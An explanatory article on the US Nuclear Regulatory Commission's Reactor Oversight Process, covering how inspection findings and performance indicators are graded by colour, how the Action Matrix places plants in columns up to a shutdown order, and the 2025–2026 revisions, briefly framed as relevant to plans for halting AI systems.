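# The Reactor Oversight Process Action Matrix: Graded Escalation Toward a Reactor Shutdown Order

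## The Reactor Oversight Process and what it replaced

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the Reactor Oversight Process to inspect the country's commercial nuclear power plants, grade the problems it finds and decide how strongly to respond. The process began on 2 April 2000. Its central tool is the Action Matrix, a published table that sorts plants into five columns by performance and lists the NRC's response for each, from routine inspection in Column 1 to a shutdown order in Column 5. Such a table is an escalation ladder, a set of responses fixed in advance, each with a stated trigger and each stronger than the last. The opposite is a discretionary halt, in which officials decide case by case whether to stop an activity. Before 2000 the NRC relied much more on case-by-case judgement, and its reasons for changing are relevant to any plan for halting an AI system.

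### The regulator, the licensee and the inspectors

The NRC licenses civilian uses of nuclear material, and writes and enforces the safety rules for them. The company that holds the NRC licence to operate a reactor, called the licensee, runs the plant and is responsible for its safety, and the NRC checks its work. Resident inspectors, who are NRC employees posted permanently at one plant, do much of the checking. Every operating plant has at least two, according to a press release from the NRC (2026), and specialists from the agency's four regional offices come in for larger inspections.

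*Seabrook Station* (Dentel, 2026), an inspection report, illustrates the routine. Between July and September 2026, five inspectors at the New Hampshire plant checked that emergency cooling and power equipment was ready, walked through four fire areas, and watched operators take their annual exams in a control-room simulator. They documented three problems, all of the lowest grade.

Glenn Dentel signed that report as a branch chief in the Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector, a name that does not appear in older accounts of the process. The 14 May 2026 edition of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (IMC 0305), the manual chapter that contains the Action Matrix, still assigns the process to the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation. The NRC has since reorganised, and its web page *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* describes the new office as a successor to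 the old one. The new office leads reactor oversight and includes the four regions, and one of its branches manages the performance statistics and the grading procedure. Under the plan that the NRC published before the reorganisation, routine decisions about a plant stay with its region. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC reorganization update*, the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation still exists but concentrates more on licensing. In the same update, an NRC official predicts that a single chain of command will make the four regions apply the process more consistently. Inconsistency between regions was already a complaint in the 1990s.

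### Cornerstones, colours and columns

According to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Basis Document* (2022), the staff who designed the process divided the agency's mission of protecting the public into three strategic performance areas, and then into seven cornerstones. The cornerstones are the areas of plant safety or security in which the NRC grades performance.

| Strategic performance area | Cornerstone | Example of a problem |
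|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | Initiating events | The plant loses its outside power supply and the reactor shuts down abruptly |
| Reactor safety | Mitigating systems | Corrosion eats through the wall of emergency cooling pipes (Seabrook, 2026) |
| Reactor safety | Barrier integrity | The metal cladding around the fuel leaks |
| Reactor safety | Emergency preparedness | Staff misapply the emergency plan during a drill |
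| Radiation safety | Public radiation safety | A package leaves the plant with surface radiation above the transport limit (Seabrook, 2026) |
| Radiation safety | Occupational radiation safety | Poor control of a radiation area exposes workers needlessly |
| Safeguards | Security | An intrusion alarm fails a test |

The four reactor safety cornerstones follow the course of an accident. An event disrupts the plant's normal operation, the systems that should respond fail, and then the barriers between the fuel and the environment fail. The emergency plan is the last defence. Harm to the public would require failures at several of these stages in the same accident.

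An inspection finding is a licensee's failure to meet a requirement or standard, which inspectors document and grade by significance. It starts as an observation, which the NRC treats as an "issue of concern" if its potential impact on safety or security warrants a closer look, as the law firm Morgan Lewis describes in *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A performance indicator is a plant statistic that the licensee reports each quarter and the NRC grades against fixed thresholds. Findings and indicators share four colours: Green for very low significance, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high.

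The colours of a plant's results determine which of the first four columns it is in. Under the criteria of May 2026, a plant with nothing worse than Green is in Column 1 and receives only the baseline inspections that every plant receives. A White finding that the licensee identified does not move it. Other White results put it in Column 2 and a single Yellow puts it in Column 3, and each of these columns brings an extra inspection. More than one Yellow, or one Red, puts it in Column 4, where the licensee works through a performance improvement plan and the NRC considers orders. Column 5 is for unacceptable performance, and a plant in it may not operate. The NRC places a plant there only when it lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will protect the public, not when its results reach a certain count of colours. Few plants reach the higher columns. *NRC Annual Assessment Places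 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reported that five of the country's 95 reactors were in Column 2 for 2025, under the earlier criteria.

The Action Matrix is based on a legal standard in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which requires the NRC to have reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety. Good performance in the seven cornerstones serves as evidence that a plant meets this standard. The matrix does not limit the agency's powers under the Act, so the NRC may order a plant to shut down at any time, whatever column it is in.

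### Ratings and the watch list

In its first years after 1975, the NRC inspected plants and enforced rules but made little attempt to judge each plant's overall performance. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a recommendation that every licensee face a periodic, intensive and open review. In response, the NRC created the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, or SALP. Every 12 to 24 months, NRC staff graded each plant in seven broad areas, later reduced to four: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support.

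David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer, spent years criticising the NRC on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* (Lochbaum, 2014) argued that the scale of these reviews was their weakness, because two years of material on a few broad topics let reviewers pick examples to support whatever they already believed about a plant. The long review period also let owners answer a bad grade by saying that the examples were old and the problems long over.

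In 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor. Senior NRC managers then began meeting to review plants and decide which belonged on a "watch list", a second system alongside the ratings. According to the NRC basis document, a listed plant usually faced a meeting with the agency's commissioners and a shutdown of one to two years, at a cost of perhaps $250 million to $500 million in the money of the time, and its owner could also suffer on Wall Street. The managers had no fixed test for listing a plant, regions treated plants differently, and the head of a region could veto the group's decision. Burkhart's *NRC Watch List Sits at 13* reported that the list held 13 reactors at one of the semi-annual reviews, including three at the Millstone station in Connecticut.

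Millstone did more than any other plant to discredit these arrangements. The NRC had found problems with how well the plant matched its approved design, and in June 1996 it placed all three reactors in Category 3 of the watch list. According to the NRC (1997), that category was for plants whose weaknesses justified keeping them shut until the licensee had shown substantial improvement, and only the Commission could authorise a restart. The category was therefore of little use as an early warning. In August the NRC ordered the licensee to hire an outside party to verify its repairs to the design records. A State of Connecticut advisory council attributed the problems to cost cutting by senior managers at the owner, Northeast Utilities, whose nuclear plants in the state had all shut down by then.

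The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined Millstone, Salem in New Jersey and Cooper in Nebraska in *Nuclear Regulation: Preventing Problem Plants Requires More Effective NRC Action* (1997). It concluded that the NRC had let long-standing safety problems persist because it trusted the plants' redundant design to keep them safe and relied heavily on operators' assurances that they would make changes. Conditions got worse in the meantime. The NRC was also slow to put plants on the watch list. GAO cited ten plants that never made the list although their indicators resembled those of plants on it, according to extracts from the report reproduced in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Effects of Nuclear Non-Regulation; Including Fire Protection* (2013). Several current and former inspectors told the auditors that they could not easily tell a safe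 plant from an unsafe one, and that the guidance on when to shut a plant down did not cover every situation.

In its own, milder review of the lessons of Millstone, the NRC (1997) called its regulatory processes "fundamentally sound" but in need of improvement, and told inspectors to check plants against the safety analyses that licensees had filed. In 1999, GAO still described NRC oversight as "inadequate and slow".

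The public, industry and Congress also complained that the NRC's actions were unpredictable. Critics called its judgements subjective and said that similar problems drew different ratings in different regions. GAO wanted the agency to act earlier and more forcefully, whereas plant owners mainly wanted to know what would trigger action. Published thresholds can address both concerns, because owners can see what the thresholds are and the regulator is committed to respond when a plant crosses one. But they address GAO's concern only if findings and indicators reveal a plant's decline in time.

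### From the 1999 proposal to the start in 2000

The staff's first attempt at a replacement failed. In March 1998 they proposed to score each inspection finding, add up the scores and compare the totals with thresholds. The commissioners disliked the numerical scoring and the weight given to enforcement. They also had doubts about colour coding, although four colours were later adopted. Meanwhile the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had drafted its own plan, which used thresholds on objective indicators to define three bands: one in which the utility responds, one in which the regulator responds, and one of unacceptable performance. Those bands became the columns of the Action Matrix, so its basic structure came from the regulated industry.

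After a four-day public workshop that autumn, the staff sent the commissioners a new proposal, SECY-99-007, on 8 January 1999. The 225-page paper, issued under the name of the agency's executive director for operations, Travers (1999), introduced the seven cornerstones and proposed to measure each through both indicators and inspections. Crossing a threshold would have the same meaning and bring the same response whether the evidence came from an indicator or an inspection. Every plant would get a minimum of baseline inspection, and the matrix would determine the agency's response if results worsened. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of David Lochbaum, Union of Concerned Scientists*, even Lochbaum commended the staff for thorough recommendations.

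The commissioners approved the concepts and a trial on 18 June 1999 in the memorandum *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999). As a condition, they required the staff to stop studying ways to calculate the combined risk of many minor problems, even though such problems might be significant together. As a result, Green findings still do not add up to a White one, however many a plant receives.

The NRC ran the trial for six months at thirteen reactors on nine sites, according to an NRC public booklet. A panel that included the trade association, the Union of Concerned Scientists and a state regulator reviewed the results. In early 2000 the staff told the commissioners that a few significant issues remained but that the process would be ready for every operating plant on 2 April (NRC, 2000). The process started on that date. In May the commissioners added an instruction to minimize deviations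 (departures from the response the matrix prescribes) and to explain each one to the public.

Senior managers still meet every year, but according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Assessment* (2017), they now review and approve the agency's actions rather than assess plants. Assessments became more frequent and were divided into more areas. In 2014, Lochbaum counted 24 graded areas, which the NRC reviewed every three months, and called the new process "less imperfect" than SALP.

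### What drove the revisions of 2025 and 2026

The latest changes stem from two legal instruments. Section 507 of the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a statute meant to speed the deployment of nuclear energy, gave the NRC a year to report to Congress on improvements that it "may implement" to make its oversight and inspection programmes as efficient as possible. It left the decision on whether to make those changes to the agency. Section 5(g) of Executive Order 14300, which President Trump issued on 23 May 2025, directed the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

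The NRC responded to Congress in July 2025 with *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025). Nearly all of the industry's more than 40 recommendations matched suggestions from the agency's own staff. The agency expected a full review of the process to save about 30% of resources. The NRC staff paper that followed cites both the Act and the order as grounds for its proposals. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted for a leaner process. Together with efficiencies from 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections, it cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* reports this figure and justifies the cut by the industry's improved performance since 2000.

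The NRC also changed the matrix on 14 May 2026, when it issued new entry criteria for Columns 2, 3 and 4 in *Change Notice 26-022* (2026). Earlier accounts of those columns are therefore out of date. Whether the reforms are safe in combination is disputed. In a letter to the NRC's chairman on 18 September 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) supported efficient regulation but doubted that the agency had adequately evaluated the cumulative effects on safety and independent oversight. It asked the agency to justify each requirement it had materially changed or removed.

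## Grading a finding or a performance indicator

An inspection finding, unlike a performance indicator, gets its colour through the significance determination process, in which inspectors screen a problem, risk analysts estimate its effect and managers agree on a grade. For example, an emergency diesel generator, which powers a plant's safety equipment if outside power fails, might not start in a monthly test. Inspectors must then establish whether the licensee was at fault, and whether the fault is serious enough to record, before anyone estimates how much it added to the risk of an accident.

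### The performance deficiency

When the generator fails, inspectors follow the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026). They ask whether the problem resulted from the licensee's failure to meet a requirement or a standard it had set for itself. They also ask whether the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause, and should have prevented the problem. If both answers are yes, the licensee has a performance deficiency. When mechanics fit the wrong part because their maintenance procedure was inadequate, the deficiency is the inadequate procedure. The generator's failure is the result of that deficiency and is not itself a finding. Inspectors can reach this conclusion using reasonable judgement, without a full root-cause investigation.

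If either answer is no, the problem gets no colour, however dangerous it is. A hidden manufacturing defect that no sensible check would have caught can raise the risk of an accident as much as bad maintenance can. Under the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), staff deal with such a defect by other means, such as writing a new rule or requiring changes to existing plants. The colours therefore measure the risk from a licensee's poor performance, which is only part of a plant's total risk.

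Some violations are handled separately through traditional enforcement, which uses severity levels and sometimes fines. It applies to violations that were wilful, that obstructed the NRC's work (for example, through inaccurate information) or that had actual consequences, such as a release of radiation above the legal limit. If the underlying deficiency would be minor or Green, inspectors by default pursue only the enforcement case. If it might be White or worse, the managers who vote on colours decide whether to pursue enforcement, a colour or both. If they choose enforcement alone, the deficiency never becomes an Action Matrix input.

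Inspectors can also drop an issue when the plant's licence or design documents are ambiguous and settling the question would take more work than it is worth. The NRC allows this only if the issue could not be worse than Green, and mere disagreement with the licensee does not qualify. After the on-site work ends, managers review open issues every week and consider dropping them. They also consider dropping an issue once headquarters staff have spent 16 hours helping with it.

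### The "more than minor" screen and its 2026 revision

A performance deficiency becomes a finding only if it is "more than minor". Inspectors used to decide this with a set of general questions and a catalogue of examples, and their decisions varied. King (2026) reported in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that the gap between NRC regions in the number of Green findings peaked in 2013. Guidance and training in 2015 narrowed the gap, but the NRC gave the training only once, and its effect faded as inspectors left. The inconsistency came up repeatedly as a concern in surveys and evaluations between 2015 and 2023.

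The replacement took effect on 18 May 2026. It moves the decision into the grading procedures and generally requires some actual impact. King, the NRC's executive director for operations, set out the principles by cornerstone:

| Cornerstone | More than minor | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | An unplanned reactor shutdown or other significant disturbance | A problem that might affect reliability in future |
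| Mitigating systems and barrier integrity | Equipment is inoperable or unavailable, or an error in its design analysis removes the grounds for presuming that it works | A loss of safety margin that leaves the equipment operable |
| Occupational and public radiation safety | An uncontrolled exposure or release, a breach of a limit, a realistic potential for overexposure, or the failure of a protective barrier in the radiation programme | A negligible effect on safety |
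| Emergency preparedness | A degraded or lost function that is important to the emergency response | Less significant problems |
| Security | A failed feature that affects the plant's defence, or a significant compromise of access control | Less significant problems |

The generator that failed to start passes this test easily. A generator that could still do its job despite a worn bearing would not, even if the wear suggested careless maintenance. The new screen is easier to apply consistently, but some early signs of trouble are no longer recorded as findings. King acknowledged that fewer Green findings would appear in public reports and that this could weaken outside confidence in the inspections. It could also affect the NRC's ability to spot causes common to several findings. The staff had considered options ranging from no change to abolishing Green findings.

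The sign-off sheet for King's paper marks the signatory for the NRC's Region III as not concurring, and the paper mentions a formal objection to the new screen. The NRC withheld both the objection and the agency's response to it from the public.

Licensees must correct every violation, including minor ones, according to the NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026). But inspectors do not routinely write up minor violations, so an outsider has little chance of seeing a pattern in them. The NRC deleted the old catalogue of examples from its manual on 1 September 2026.

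When the NRC introduced the screen, it said the change was limited to the line between minor and Green. Later revisions to radiation safety went further. A compromised ability to assess workers' doses and a substantial potential for overexposure used to be thresholds for a grade above Green. Under the NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026), issued in August, they now show only that a deficiency is more than minor. Four days later, the NRC's *Change Notice 26-036* (2026) changed the grading of findings about radioactive discharges and transport. Both notices also removed from grading the principle that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. Some problems that could once have been White or worse may now be Green, at least in occupational radiation safety.

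### Initial screening

The same questions that separate minor from Green also identify the deficiencies that need a closer look. An inspector first assigns the deficiency to a cornerstone. If the problem affects several, the inspector and managers settle on one. The inspector then follows a routing table in the NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026). Security, radiation and emergency planning each have their own grading procedure. For the other cornerstones, the inspector answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the plant was shut down at the time and whether the problem concerns fire protection or operator training. If none of the special cases applies, the deficiency goes to the procedure for reactors at power.

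The generator belongs to the mitigating systems cornerstone. If it were out of service for longer than the plant's licence allows, the finding would typically need a detailed risk evaluation, while a brief outage would screen to Green.

Staff who think that the questions have produced the wrong answer must take the case to an Inspection Finding Review Board, a management meeting, and the director of the Division of Reactor Oversight must approve the change. This rule applies whether staff want a stricter or a milder result. The board also normally meets when a finding does not screen to Green. It agrees on what the licensee did wrong and on a plan for the evaluation, and its chair becomes the only person who speaks for the NRC to the licensee's management on the matter.

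### Core damage frequency and the colour thresholds

A senior reactor analyst, an NRC risk specialist, now estimates how much the deficiency raised the danger. The analyst uses a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to an accident, with a probability for each. One result is the core damage frequency, the estimated yearly probability that an accident damages the reactor core. Another is the large early release frequency, the estimated yearly probability of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to get away. The colour depends on the increase over the plant's normal level:

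| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 10⁻⁶ or less | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| White | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁷, up to 10⁻⁶ |
| Yellow | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ |
| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁵ |

An increase of 10⁻⁵ per year is one extra core damage accident in 100,000 years of operation. The thresholds for a large early release are ten times stricter because such a release would do far more harm to the public than a damaged core inside an intact containment building.

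Suppose that the plant's core damage frequency is normally 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year and that it would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year if the generator were always broken. The difference is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. The generator was broken for only part of the year, so the analyst multiplies the difference by that fraction. For 30 days:

(2 × 10⁻⁴ − 1 × 10⁻⁵) × 30/365 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵

The finding is Yellow. If the generator had been broken for only ten days, the result would be about 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the finding would be White. At this plant, the finding would turn White after about two days, Yellow after 19 days and Red after 192 days.

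A licensee would therefore begin by contesting the exposure time. The monthly test shows that the generator worked 30 days ago and does not work now, but it may not show when the generator broke. If nothing fixes the date, analysts commonly assume half the interval between tests, here 15 days. A licensee with evidence of a later failure would ask for less. If the fault dated from the last maintenance job, the full 30 days would count. The NRC also includes any repair time during which the equipment could not do its job, and this can matter more than it seems:

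| Assumption | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Broken for the full 30 days | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Yellow |
| Broken for half the test interval, 15 days | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ | White |
| Half the test interval plus 5 days of repair | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ | Yellow |
| Broken for 30 days, but a portable generator reduces the higher frequency from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | White |

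The last row illustrates a second line of argument. A licensee can claim that other equipment would have supplied power, or that operators would have got the failed generator running before the core overheated. The NRC might doubt that the operators could have done it in time. The two sides may also disagree about whether the same fault could have disabled the plant's other emergency generator. If it could, the risk is much higher, because the plant loses its backup as well.

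White and Yellow each span a factor of ten, so most disagreements of this size would not change a grade, but they can when the estimate is near a boundary. In the 30-day case, the licensee needs to reduce the estimate by just over a third to change the grade from Yellow to White.

The NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026) acknowledges that analysts have to use judgement and that the work often takes "a certain degree of skill of the craft" because findings vary so much. An analyst may depart from the agency's risk handbook but must document the reason. A second analyst then has at least five working days to review the evaluation. The reviewer checks whether the main assumptions are reasonable, whether others would be equally valid, and whether the result is consistent with similar past cases. Because the thresholds are fixed, much of the discretion in a grade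 lies in the inputs, where other people can see and challenge it.

The descriptions of the colours have also changed. Gavrilas (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, still described White as low to moderate significance and Yellow as substantial. White now means low and Yellow means moderate. The NRC made the corresponding change to the Action Matrix chapter in May 2026 to match new definitions in its enforcement policy. The revision of the main grading chapter did not alter how staff evaluate potential findings above Green, so an increase of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year is still Yellow, and a new letter that calls it moderate describes the same risk as an older letter that called it substantial.

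### The review panel, the conference and the appeal

The Significance and Enforcement Review Panel must approve every White, Yellow or Red grade before it becomes official. The panel has four voting members. The sponsor comes from the region or office responsible for the finding. The other three represent the Division of Reactor Oversight, the technical division that covers the subject (for the generator, the Division of Risk Assessment), and the Office of Enforcement. All four vote on both the colour and any enforcement action.

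The panel decides by consensus, which the NRC defines as a result that every member at least generally accepts. The representative of the Division of Reactor Oversight judges whether the panel has reached consensus. If it has not, the members write one-page statements of their positions and meet again, usually within two weeks. If they still disagree, the case goes to deputy office directors and the deputy regional administrator, and then to more senior managers. The head of a region therefore has no veto of the kind that existed under the old watch list. The members may agree by email on a straightforward White finding, but they must meet for a Yellow or Red one.

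If the panel grades the finding Green, the decision is final. Otherwise, the licensee receives a letter with a preliminary colour. Sometimes the staff lack the information to make reasonable assumptions, and the choice of assumptions could move the grade across several thresholds. In that case, the staff grade the finding only as "greater than Green" in the letter and list the information needed to determine the colour.

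The licensee can respond in writing or at a regulatory conference, a public meeting with the NRC. In the generator case, it might use test records to show when the machine last worked, or timed drills to show how quickly operators could connect a portable one. The staff weigh this evidence and issue a final letter. The panel must approve a change to another colour above Green, but a reduction to Green does not normally need another panel. If the licensee does not respond, a preliminary White, Yellow or Red becomes final. If the preliminary grade was only "greater than Green", the panel meets again to choose a colour.

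The NRC aims to finish grading a finding within 255 days of identifying the problem. Staff use the best information available at the time, which gives them a reason not to wait indefinitely for another study from either side.

A licensee that disagrees with the final colour may appeal, usually within 30 days under the NRC's letters. The grounds are narrow. For example, a licensee might argue that the staff departed from their own guidance or ignored facts about the plant that it had already given them. An appeal that does not meet the listed conditions gets no further review. A licensee has good reason to present its full case at the regulatory conference, because the appeal is not a second one. The NRC (2026) did not change this procedure in its spring and summer 2026 revisions, so the November 2024 edition is still current.

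People outside the NRC and the company can check a grade mainly by reading the inspection report. The NRC's *Power Reactor Inspection Reports* (2026) says the report must contain enough detail for a knowledgeable reader to reconstruct the reasoning behind its conclusions.

### Grading without a risk model

A risk model can estimate how a broken generator affects core damage frequency, but it cannot readily do so for an unlocked gate or a late warning to local authorities. The NRC therefore grades such findings using fixed criteria about what went wrong.

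In emergency preparedness, inspectors compare the licensee's failure with the planning standards in federal regulations. The most important standards cover functions such as classifying an emergency, notifying the authorities and recommending how to protect the public. A deficiency that degrades or defeats one of these functions matters more than one that affects a supporting part of the plan. Inspectors must also grade problems exposed by an actual emergency. The NRC revised this grading procedure in May 2026 to clarify which levels of significance apply and to make grades more consistent.

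The NRC grades security findings under several procedures. Its *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) covers physical protection, control of nuclear material and protection of sensitive information. Separate procedures cover cybersecurity and force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack tests the guards. The NRC does not publish those two, so outsiders cannot check a grade against the criteria as they can with the generator.

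The NRC links these grades to the numerical ones by defining the colours in words. White means a minimal reduction in safety margin and Yellow a significant one, with the cornerstone's objectives still met in both cases. Red may mean an unacceptable loss of margin, although enough may remain to prevent undue risk to the public. A Yellow security finding and a Yellow generator finding therefore carry the same weight in the Action Matrix. The NRC made that policy judgement in advance, and no calculation shows that the two findings are equally dangerous.

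The staff may use Appendix M of the grading manual, which relies on qualitative judgement, when no suitable risk model or set of fixed criteria exists for a problem, or when they cannot adequately determine the inputs to an existing one. Unless a procedure specifically sends a case to Appendix M, the review panel must hold a planning meeting to approve its use and must confirm that the deficiency is more than minor. The panel then meets again to decide on the preliminary colour. These rules make it harder for staff to switch to judgement just because they dislike a model's result.

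Even in ordinary cases, the panel may consider qualitative factors that make the risk estimate look too high or too low, and the second analyst is supposed to point them out. The NRC calls its approach "risk-informed", as distinct from "risk-based", in which the calculation alone would determine the grade.

### How the serious findings came to light

Gavrilas reported a staff review of 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024. About 65 percent became evident on their own or came from three kinds of inspection work: reactive inspections after an event, follow-up on licensees' event reports, and the annual samples in which resident inspectors examine how a plant corrected selected problems. The other 35 percent came from NRC inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety.

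These two groups account for all 84 findings. By the staff's breakdown, scheduled inspections of reactor equipment and engineering produced essentially none of the serious findings, apart from the annual samples. This suggests that a serious grade for a reactor problem usually follows a visible failure or event, though the inspections may still be useful if they prompt licensees to fix things beforehand.

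The generator would fit this pattern, because the NRC counts equipment that fails a test on demand as self-revealed. If an engineer had noticed the fault on a routine walk through the plant and entered it in the company's corrective action system, it would count as licensee-identified. So would a degraded part that staff find during a test the generator passes. Since May 2026, whether a White finding counts towards a plant's column has depended on this distinction. In the ten-day version of the example, the finding is White either way, but it is an Action Matrix input only if the generator failed the test.

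The industry would like a broader definition. At a July 2025 public meeting, Nuclear Energy Institute representatives asked the NRC to consider giving licensees credit for alerts from plant equipment and from workers' electronic radiation monitors, according to *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2025). The current definition treats valid alarms from such monitors as self-revealing.

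Serious findings have also become rarer. According to King, their yearly average since 2015 is about 70 percent lower than in 2000–2014. King attributed much of the drop to plant modifications that reduced the risk from any given equipment failure, and some to changed security thresholds. For example, if a plant installs another source of emergency power, the same generator failure adds less risk, so it can get a milder colour even if the maintenance was just as bad. A lower count of White and Yellow findings is therefore good evidence that plants are safer, but weaker evidence that they are better run.

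### Unplanned scrams and the other indicators

A scram is a sudden shutdown of the reactor, either automatic or by the operators. Scrams are a safety measure, but each unplanned one means that something upset the plant, and it tests the equipment and the crew. The indicator counts the unplanned scrams over the previous four quarters and adjusts for how long the reactor was critical, meaning that it was sustaining a nuclear chain reaction:

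Indicator = unplanned scrams while critical × 7,000 / critical hours

The long-standing thresholds for unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours (about 80 percent of a year) are above 3 for White, above 6 for Yellow and above 25 for Red. A reactor with four unplanned scrams in 8,000 critical hours has a value of 4 × 7,000 / 8,000 = 3.5, which is White. With three scrams, its value would have been 2.6, which is Green. Seven scrams would have made it Yellow, and 29 would have made it Red.

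The adjustment for hours matters at plants that have been shut down for long periods. Two scrams in 4,000 critical hours give a rate of 3.5 per 7,000 critical hours. Three scrams in a year are White only if the reactor was critical for less than 7,000 hours.

This grade requires no risk analyst, panel or conference. Disputes are mostly about whether an event should count, and the NRC settles them through written answers to "frequently asked questions". In July 2025, for example, the staff ruled that a disputed event at Turkey Point in Florida counted toward an indicator, according to Benney. Although a licensee can contest a generator's exposure time, it cannot argue that a particular scram was harmless. This makes the indicator predictable but crude, because a smooth shutdown and a difficult one count the same. A separate indicator covers scrams with complications.

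The indicators have changed less than the findings. In 2025, the NRC planned to review them all together and develop new ones, but it dropped the plan after industry representatives pointed out that the agency already had access to useful plant data. King wrote that the staff would instead review indicators case by case from January 2026. The representatives had suggested removing the indicator for scrams with complications as a duplicate, and questioned the one that tracks the performance of important safety systems. As of 28 August 2026, the NRC had last reissued its manual chapter on indicators in December 2024.

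In 2026, the NRC changed how it checks licensees' data. Inspectors used to verify samples under a dedicated procedure, which the NRC has removed from the baseline programme and made optional. King argued that the checks had found few violations, and that very few of those had changed a plant's column. Inspectors can still examine the data during other work, and the NRC still checks emergency preparedness data every two years.

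By then, the indicators had stopped providing much information. The average number of indicators above Green each year was 86 percent lower in 2015–2024 than in the previous 15 years. Every one in the later decade involved a kind of disturbance in plant operation that inspectors follow up individually anyway.

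## Placing a plant in Columns 1 to 3

Once the colours are final, placing a plant in a column takes little judgement. The NRC applies the criteria it issued on 14 May 2026 to the plant's open Action Matrix inputs, which are the graded findings and indicators that still count. Each column has its own inspection, demands on the licensee and level of NRC management.

| Column | Open inputs | NRC inspection | What the NRC expects of the licensee | NRC official who meets the licensee |
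|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All Green, apart from any White findings that the licensee identified itself | Baseline only | Correct problems through its own programme and evaluate the causes of any White finding | None |
| 2 | One or more other White inputs, and nothing worse | Baseline plus procedure 95001 | The same, plus a joint evaluation if several White inputs fall in one cornerstone | Branch chief or division director |
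| 3 | One Yellow | Baseline plus procedure 95002 | Evaluate the causes together and determine whether a weak safety culture contributed | Regional administrator or a designee |

A plant with only White inputs is in Column 2, no matter how many it has. White inputs also do not change the column of a plant with a single Yellow. A second Yellow, or one Red, puts the plant in Column 4.

The exception in Column 1 covers findings but not performance indicators. If the emergency generator from the earlier example fails its monthly test and the NRC grades the finding White, the plant moves to Column 2. If an engineer finds the same fault during a routine walk-through, the plant stays in Column 1. Inspectors still review the licensee's evaluation of the fault, but as one of their annual samples of corrected problems, which takes less effort than procedure 95001.

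### The extra inspections

Procedures 95001 and 95002 cover supplemental inspections, which are extra inspections that a plant's column triggers. Under 95001, inspectors mainly check the licensee's own account of what went wrong. The meeting with the licensee afterwards can be a conference call.

Under 95002, the region also does its own assessment of how far the problem extends. The follow-up meeting should be public unless it concerns security. If inspectors find that a weak safety culture contributed and the licensee missed this, the NRC may ask for an independent assessment of that culture. The region also considers one additional team inspection of how the licensee finds and fixes problems. After three years in Column 3, the licensee may have to explain itself to the commissioners. The NRC's *Recommendation to Revise the Definition of Degraded Cornerstone* (2015) put the Column 2 inspection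 at about 40 hours and the Column 3 inspection at about 200.

Few plants are placed in Column 2 or Column 3. Davies counted five of 95 reactors in Column 2 for 2025, and Gavrilas wrote in June 2025 that only two plants had moved to Column 3 since 2016. Both figures predate the new criteria, which can move a plant to a lower column without any change in how well its owner runs it. The NRC staff estimated that licensees themselves identified about 20 percent of the White findings from 2015 to 2024. The estimate is rough because inspection reports did not always make clear who had identified a finding.

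### When an input starts to count

A finding counts from the first day of the quarter in which the inspection ended. Most inspections end at the exit meeting, where inspectors tell the licensee what they found. An inspection covered by the resident inspectors' quarterly report counts as ending on the last day of the quarter. The NRC usually decides the final colour months later and backdates it to the first day of the quarter in which the inspection ended.

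A finding can count from a date long before the NRC's final letter. Suppose inspectors raise a problem at an exit meeting on 30 June and the NRC takes 255 days, the most it aims to take, to issue the letter. The letter arrives on 12 March, but the finding counts from 1 April of the previous year, more than 11 months earlier.

A late decision can change which column a plant was in months earlier. In an example from the NRC's manual, a plant is in Column 3 because of a Yellow finding, which closes in the middle of the first quarter. In March, inspectors finish another inspection and report a possible violation, which the NRC grades Yellow near the end of June. The second finding counts from 1 January, when the first was still open. The plant therefore had two Yellow inputs at once and belongs in Column 4 from that date, even though the first finding closed before inspectors reported the second.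 The NRC must then schedule the larger Column 4 inspection.

This rule ensures that problems that occurred together count together even when grading is slow, though it may seem harsh. Without it, a licensee could benefit from prolonging the argument over a second finding until the first had closed. A finding under appeal still counts until the staff notify the licensee in writing that they have changed its grade.

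Indicators involve less delay. The licensee submits its data about 21 days after the quarter ends, and the result counts for that whole quarter. If a region can see in advance that an indicator will cross a threshold, it may start planning an inspection, but it cannot move the plant to another column until the NRC has reviewed and posted the final data.

### How an input closes

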